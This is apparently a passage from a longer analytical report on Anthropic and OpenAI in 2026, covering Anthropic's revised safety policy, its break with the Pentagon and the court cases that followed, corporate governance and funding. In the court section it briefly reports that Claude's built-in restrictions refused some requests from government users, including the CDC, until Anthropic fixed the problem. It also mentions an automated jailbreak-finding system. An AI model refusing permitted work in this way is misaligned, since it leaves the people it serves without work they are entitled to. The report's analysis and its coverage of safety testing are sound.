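Anthropic defends the new policy by arguing that rigid promises suit AI badly. In 2023 its models were mostly chatbots, and by 2026 they could browse the web, write software and work for long periods on their own. Rules that made sense for chatbots could waste effort on the newer models or miss the real danger. Anthropic also claims that the old policy succeeded where it was practical. To meet ASL-3, it developed filters that block dangerous questions about weapons "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Amodei later listed the same safeguards among the decisions that had cost Anthropic most. Both accounts may be true, because the company has since changed the filters, but the less the filters cost, the less they show about what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

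In place of hard commitments, Anthropic now offers more information. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and shares the full text with at least 200 employees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers unreleased models, lists ways the company might be underestimating the danger, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Anthropic also sets itself public goals. In October, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded that it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months before its deadline. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. This was a meaningful goal, although Anthropic chose it and judged whether it had succeeded.

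Outside review could make the reports more trustworthy. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete version of the report, and they publish their conclusions. Mowshowitz noted in October that METR had questioned the method of Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low. But a review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Even then, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether to go ahead, and they can do so despite a review that embarrasses them.

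A promise to show restraint if rivals do the same is a real commitment, and it can help careful companies trust each other. The objection that a promise which yields to competition is no promise is therefore too harsh in its simplest form. But Anthropic's original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on anyone else. Anthropic was telling competitors that it would stop racing at some point, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company's restraint slows others down only if they believe in it.

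Anthropic has sometimes been more cautious than its rules required. It held back Mythos, and on 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. Both decisions count against the simplest structural view. But because they were voluntary, a competitor couldn't have relied on them and can't tell how long similar restraint will last. Under the 2023 policy, an outsider who knew Anthropic's test results could tell when the company was supposed to stop. Now the outsider would also need to know how strong its competitors' unreleased models are and how well they are protected, which those companies mostly keep secret.

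## Military work and the break with the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. The same week, it refused to lift two limits on how the American military could use Claude, even though Pete Hegseth had told its leaders in person what he would do if they refused. Hegseth runs the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Until this dispute, Anthropic and its rivals had been growing more alike in their military work.

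### From bans to contracts

Four large AI developers loosened their rules on military use within about 13 months.

| Company | Date | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | No use for "military and warfare" or for developing weapons | Dropped the military ban, kept a ban on developing or using weapons |
| Anthropic | June and November 2024 | No exceptions to its usage policy for governments | Allowed some agencies to use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence, then offered it to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon |
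| Meta | November 2024 | No military use of its Llama models | Opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors |
| Google | February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Removed its list of uses it would not pursue |

OpenAI said its new rule would allow work such as helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, secure software. By December 2024 it had also agreed to help the weapons maker Anduril defend against drones. Google had made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a project that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Demis Hassabis, who had sold DeepMind to Google on condition that its technology stay out of military use, co-wrote the 2025 announcement and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

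In June 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay OpenAI up to $200 million, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same limit.

Anthropic was an early and willing supplier. According to the undisputed facts of the later dispute, set out in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic built special models for them, called Claude Gov, and the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. By January 2026 its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations. Opponents of military AI would call this downward convergence, but Amodei would disagree because he thinks democracies need the technology to defend themselves.

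Anthropic's military terms had always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", but the company had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models.

### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two. From early December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the talks, exchanged draft wording by email.

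Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws, so "lawful" was too weak a test.

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic put into the court record media reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation as a reason for distrust. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to that use of the technology.

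On 9 January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The order turned a negotiation with one supplier into a rule for all of them, which is a plain case of coercive pressure.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the Pentagon or anyone affiliated with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it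 is essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access requested. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He also said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little at the time. The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit, partly because a clause that seems harmless in peacetime could be harmful in a war. Anthropic worried that the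 law, and the Pentagon's intentions, could change.

### The week of the break

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

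That night Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network. He had said shortly before that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and he asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. OpenAI also said that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

In a memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of the messaging about it "straight up lies". He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for supporting regulation, keeping its red lines and not supporting Trump. The memo leaked within days, and he apologised for its tone. The old feud between the companies' leaders probably made his language harsher, but readers can check his complaint about the safeguards against the contract wording OpenAI published.

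Michael set out the legal case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that the company could disable or alter its model during operations, had demanded "an approval role" in military decisions, and had grown hostile in the press. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

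### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI has published only extracts from its agreement, so any comparison is provisional. It published the first on 28 February. It announced changes on 2 March, after critics objected that the surveillance clause mostly repeated existing law.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Broad military use with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Same |
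| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Same |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information, within existing law | No intentional surveillance of Americans at home, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, plus OpenAI's own safety filters, cloud-only use and security-cleared staff | Same |

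The biggest difference is over weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI's clause could therefore allow a use that Anthropic's would forbid. OpenAI argues that its contract ties the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when they signed it, so loosening those rules later wouldn't change what the contract allows. It also points out that keeping its models in the cloud keeps them out of the weapons themselves. This does restrict their use, but a model in a data centre could still help choose targets.

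The two companies' terms on surveillance became much closer after the change. American agencies can legally buy location records and other personal data that they might otherwise need a warrant to collect, and AI makes it far easier to combine such data into profiles of individuals. Amodei wrote in his memo that the Pentagon had offered near the end to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. OpenAI's new clause explicitly covers purchased data, but it still depends on the word "intentional", which could excuse surveillance the Pentagon described as incidental to something else. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a further agreement to use its models.

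OpenAI had stronger means of enforcement than Anthropic, at least on paper. It could run its own filters and place cleared staff near the work, while Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. But OpenAI had conceded the principle that mattered most to Hegseth, because its contract started by permitting all lawful purposes and defined most of the exceptions by reference to law.

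The two sets of terms therefore differed less than either company's supporters tend to suggest. They probably differed most on autonomous weapons. Michael's email of 4 March is further evidence that the Pentagon thought an agreement with Anthropic was possible.

Other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's rule too. xAI had agreed to all lawful use of its AI on classified systems days before Anthropic's deadline. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. Google and the Pentagon reportedly agreed that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google would have no right to veto lawful decisions. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for lawful operational use with a longer list of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, three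 of Anthropic's backers.

Finding substitutes still took time. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. One case went to Lin in San Francisco. The other had to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, because Congress gave that court sole authority to review designations under the second law.

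The law in the California case dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, striking down the designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and most of the agencies' orders carrying out Trump's instruction. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

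Lin found that the government had largely abandoned its original case. By the summer it no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it didn't believe this. Michael had kept negotiating, and officials were discussing how to use Mythos. According to news reports in the record, the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had started deploying Mythos. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) made a similar observation in May.

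She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute disagreed. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) argues that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer's was the only outside brief for the government listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), while fifteen supported Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google.

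On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The United States was then fighting a war with Iran, and the judges weighed interference in the military's AI supply against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

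The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion's central sentence, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no switch to turn Claude off, but it shaped each new version's behavior in training, and the Pentagon could not use old versions indefinitely.

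Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority also cited times when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident and found it less troubling. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some requests, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

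Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" appears in the law beside words like "sabotage", it should cover only deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, the law was never meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label.

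The two courts disagree less about the designations than the results suggest, because the laws have different definitions. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. The courts do disagree about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term.

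This disagreement matters for other suppliers because any company that keeps its own limits is in danger if the Pentagon punished the refusal, while a quieter company might negotiate an exception if the Pentagon punished the publicity. Hegseth offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed, which supports the D.C. Circuit's account. But a buyer who merely disliked the terms could have accepted Amodei's offer of an orderly exit. Both motives were probably present, and the refusal explains the timing of the punishment better than its severity.

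On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2026) complained in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own discussions pointed to a different kind of threat. Also on Lawfare, Morse (2026) found three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive, and predicted on 20 November that it would probably rehear this one too, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

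The request was still pending in the latest reports, from late November, so at the start of December 2026 the designation under the 2018 law remained in force and Claude was barred from Pentagon work. Lin's ruling still protected Anthropic's business with other agencies and its contractors' work outside the Pentagon.

### What the refusal cost

The July 2025 contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $14 billion in February 2026. It is unclear how much of that contract money Anthropic lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but the government told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

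Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures against it stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. Its total revenue for 2026 could fall by multiple billions of dollars, at least twenty times the most it could have earned from the contract in a year. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

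Nexstar Media (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's finance chief put the possible loss at anywhere from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions. By September Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). As a litigant, Anthropic had an interest in making the harm look large, and it has not published figures that would let outsiders check the September claim. The broadest measures lasted only from 27 February to 26 March, when Lin suspended them. Given how much of the ban Lin blocked, a loss in the hundreds of millions seems more likely for 2026, although lost future contracts could add to it.

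Anthropic also gained from the dispute. On 28 February Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that Americans deleted ChatGPT about four times as often that day as the day before. The dispute doesn't account for every new Claude user, because Anthropic's advertising campaign that month had also been drawing attention to the app. The downloads may also bring in little money, since Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over the company's Pentagon deal, and Microsoft supported Anthropic in court. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the designation. Lin replied that the rise reflected the protection her injunction had given the company.

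The refusal is still one of Anthropic's strongest costly signals. Amodei knew the threatened penalty two days before he refused, and he could not have known that a judge would suspend most of it or that customers would rally to the company. Accepting the term would also have hurt Anthropic, because some employees might have left and its reputation for caution would have suffered. But OpenAI signed despite similar pressure from its own staff, so a company could evidently choose to accept that kind of harm.

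The episode also shows two kinds of pressure on suppliers to adopt similar terms. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days of taking the work that Anthropic had refused, while critics were comparing the two companies. This is weak evidence for Amodei's race to the top, since OpenAI's own users and employees were demanding the change. Pressure from the Pentagon had a stronger effect. Every other large supplier accepted lawful use as the starting point, though their exceptions still varied. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the September ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what else might count as a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade group, had backed Anthropic in court, but its worry is reasonable, because a contractor that doesn't know what counts as a risk has a reason to concede more than the Pentagon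 asks for.

Any customer can choose another supplier, and Lin never questioned the Pentagon's right to do so. Hegseth's order to contractors went much further, banning "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military and supply Anthropic with computing, so the ban, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between the two. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon, which accounted for less than 1% of its revenue, but it could not have run Claude for long without those companies' computing.

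## Who controls the two companies and how they earn money

Amazon and Google, which supply computing that Anthropic could not do without, now own much of the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% after Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Neither can vote those shares on ordinary company business. Anthropic's leaders have spent years building a structure meant to stop investors from changing the company's purpose. OpenAI also had a protective structure, in which a non-profit board had complete legal control. That board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 but could not keep him out.

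### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, gives the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good.

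This leaves nearly everything to the directors. Under Delaware law they have done their duty if a decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these interests, so people harmed by a model can't. The shareholders who sue must together own 2% of the shares in an unlisted company, but in a listed one $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. The listing therefore made it much easier for investors to sue, whether they think Anthropic is too cautious or too reckless, though they would probably lose in either case.

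A company can also give up its public benefit corporation status, as Musk's xAI did without announcing it. If Anthropic's legal form protects its purpose, most of that protection must come from the rules on who elects its board.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, at the close of a funding round, and gave it a class of shares called Class T (*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). These shares have no claim on profits, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they can elect rose in steps, and since February 2026 it has been four of the seven.

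The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The founders helped pick the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

As of November 2026, four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees have no financial stake in the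 company, but one who might want a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. None of the four became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can give advice and change the directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to warn them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

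Four of the seven board seats belong to the trust, but one of them was empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an online post from that time. In it, loops worked out who had elected each director. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and other shareholders had chosen Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust's fourth director had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. This left the two groups equal in number, and the charter let the chief executive break ties. If loops is right, the trust's choices had outnumbered the others only from Narasimhan's appointment in mid-April until that resignation.

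The trust also lacks full control over one of its four seats. When the trustees fill this "designated" seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by 凤凰网. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Listed companies normally give this job to an independent committee, but Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board (*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL). The trust can therefore be sure of only three seats, and in a serious dispute with the founders, employees might decide who has the majority.

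The founders gained power in the listing. A company owned by the seven founders now holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute that percentage. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. Founder control is common among technology companies, including Meta, so in this respect Anthropic became more like the rest of the industry. Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share lapses and the trust has the most power on the board.

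It is harder to say who could abolish the trust. According to loops's reading of the pre-listing charter, the trust's share could be turned into an ordinary one only with the trust's own consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. But in 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The trust agreement was still private in October, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque for that reason. A founders' bloc of 50.1% makes a hostile takeover of the trust by outside investors unlikely, but it protects the trust much less from the founders themselves.

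### What Anthropic told investors about safety

A prospectus is a useful source because a company can be sued for misleading investors in it. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company wanted credit for its mission while sounding as normal as possible. The prospectus mentioned the danger of human extinction only briefly and treated misaligned AI mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

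He also identified the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. According to him, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. A month earlier, Amodei, its chief executive, had publicly given the same development as his first reason for alarm. Both statements could be true, and together they describe a race.

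The softer language on extinction is less telling, because lawyers write prospectuses cautiously and a company can't easily put a number on that risk. Still, investors who read only the prospectus would have learned less about Anthropic's view of the danger than people who read its employees' public posts.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

OpenAI's structure looked stronger than Anthropic's in November 2023 because investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on who ran the company. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no public example, and Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

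Part of the background to Altman's dismissal was a quarrel over a paper on costly signals in AI, which Helen Toner, one of the four, had co-written that October. The paper cited Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude as an example of restraint and criticised how OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Altman complained that it harmed OpenAI. After dismissing him, the directors approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. Amodei declined both proposals, so the 2020 split remained.

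Many of the employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. When Altman returned, three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The new board hired a law firm to review the dismissal, and the firm concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety.

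The dispute was not about a model, so the episode is poor evidence that investors will overrule a board that tries to stop a dangerous one. By failing to explain themselves, the directors also lost much of the support they might have had. Anthropic's arrangement for its designated seat formally gives employees a little of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally. Whether that makes the trust safer depends on what the employees want, and they own shares too, so a long delay in releasing a model could cost them a lot of money.

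### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the plan in court. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the proposal to end the non-profit's control. In a letter to staff, Altman described the public benefit corporation as the standard form for AGI labs and named Anthropic and xAI as examples. xAI had by then dropped the form, but the letter is still unusually direct evidence of imitation.

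OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

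| | Anthropic, since its listing | OpenAI, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation |
| Who elects directors | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders' vote decides the other three | The foundation elects all of them |
| That body's financial stake | None | 26% |
| Who normally decides on a release | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy | The chief executive or someone he designates |
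| Who else can stop one | The board could step in, but has no explicit mandate to decide | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Agreement with a state regulator | None comparable | Yes, with California's attorney general |

The two companies now have the same legal form, and at each one a body with a public purpose chooses most or all of the directors. Both also leave routine release decisions to the chief executive. On paper, OpenAI has the stronger check on releases, because its committee has an express power to halt them. This is hard to reconcile with how the two companies are usually seen.

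OpenAI's safeguard also has weaknesses. Most of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board too, and the foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined that board in September 2026. He can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

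It is hard to say whether the two companies' legal forms have converged on a stricter or a looser standard. OpenAI's old structure capped investors' profits and put the mission first, so OpenAI loosened its structure by adopting Anthropic's form. But the regulators obtained a power to halt releases that OpenAI had not spelled out before, and they did so because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so it has never faced that kind of supervision.

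### How much money they need

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and $65 billion in May at $965 billion. On 1 June it filed confidentially to list its shares. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, described the resulting initial public offering as the largest on record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, and the shares closed the next day at $88.91. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had also sold $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales after fees.

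The new money would cover about 13% of the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic has contracted to pay, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $17 billion a quarter. To honour these contracts, Anthropic has to keep growing, but it doesn't have to train ever stronger models.

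Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on the measure. Mowshowitz points out that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, and that most of an $80 billion accounting loss came from the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

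OpenAI publishes less. In November 2025 Altman put its computing plans at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and early in 2026 it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. Both figures include plans as well as signed contracts, so neither is directly comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026, including up to $50 billion from Amazon, and reportedly expected to keep burning cash until about 2030. As of late November it was not planning to list its shares before 2027. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia now own part of both companies.

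Anthropic's investors have some influence that doesn't depend on votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make up to $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, has offered to lend Anthropic the money to rent it, and has bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Zinner warns that such rights don't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company. But a revenue target influences managers even without a threat, because they know how much funding they would lose by missing it.

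### Money from the Gulf

Amodei was unusually frank about how the need for capital changed one of Anthropic's limits. In July 2025 Wired published parts of a message in which he told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Anthropic had until then avoided close ties with Gulf governments. In 2024 it had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic, although a fund owned by Abu Dhabi bought the largest part.

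He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and wrote that he was not thrilled about it. But he added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money.

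Amodei made a new distinction between owning shares and hosting computers. He thought that large AI data centres in the Gulf would give authoritarian governments real power over the technology, but that a purely financial stake would not. He still saw a danger in the stake, because funds that might invest again would have some soft power over Anthropic and might later ask for more. He proposed to accept money that came without such conditions and to refuse if the funds asked for them.

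His explanation for the change is close to the structural view. Anthropic had wanted AI companies to stay out of the region, but others had gone in, and he concluded that Anthropic was stuck in a race to the bottom it had failed to prevent. OpenAI had taken money from MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, in 2024, and in May 2025 it announced a huge data centre there. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and MGX invested in February 2026.

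This is partial downward convergence, since Amodei still objected to the data centres. It also shows that the legal structure can't prevent convergence when the company's own leader chooses it. No shareholder outvoted Amodei and no trustee had to be removed. He made the decision himself because he thought a company short of capital would lose its place at the front, and with it the influence that justified building the models.

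### Subscribers, advertisers and businesses

In 2025 Anthropic earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses, many of which paid to use Claude for programming. OpenAI reportedly earned about 70% of its revenue from consumers, mostly ChatGPT subscribers, though only about one user in 20 paid and the rest cost money to serve.

Altman had said in 2024 that he found combining advertising with AI unsettling and saw it as a last resort. In January 2026 OpenAI too relaxed a limit when it needed money, announcing that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest subscription. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see users' conversations.

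In February 2026, just before its Super Bowl advertisement, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that people tell a chatbot private things, and that a company that depended on ads would want to keep them talking longer than was useful. It also wrote that it would explain why if it ever had to revisit the decision, so the promise leaves room to reverse it, as its safety framework does. Altman replied that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI had to find a way to serve the many who couldn't pay.

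Anthropic's promise not to run ads is weak as a costly signal because the company gave up little revenue by making it. Businesses that pay for every request would not accept ads in the answers, and Claude had too few free users to earn much from advertisers. OpenAI would have given up far more by making the same promise.

The two companies' customers are also becoming more alike. In spring 2026 OpenAI said that businesses brought in more than 40% of its revenue and that it expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year. Anthropic gained many new consumers after its break with the Pentagon.

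### Do customers explain more than values?

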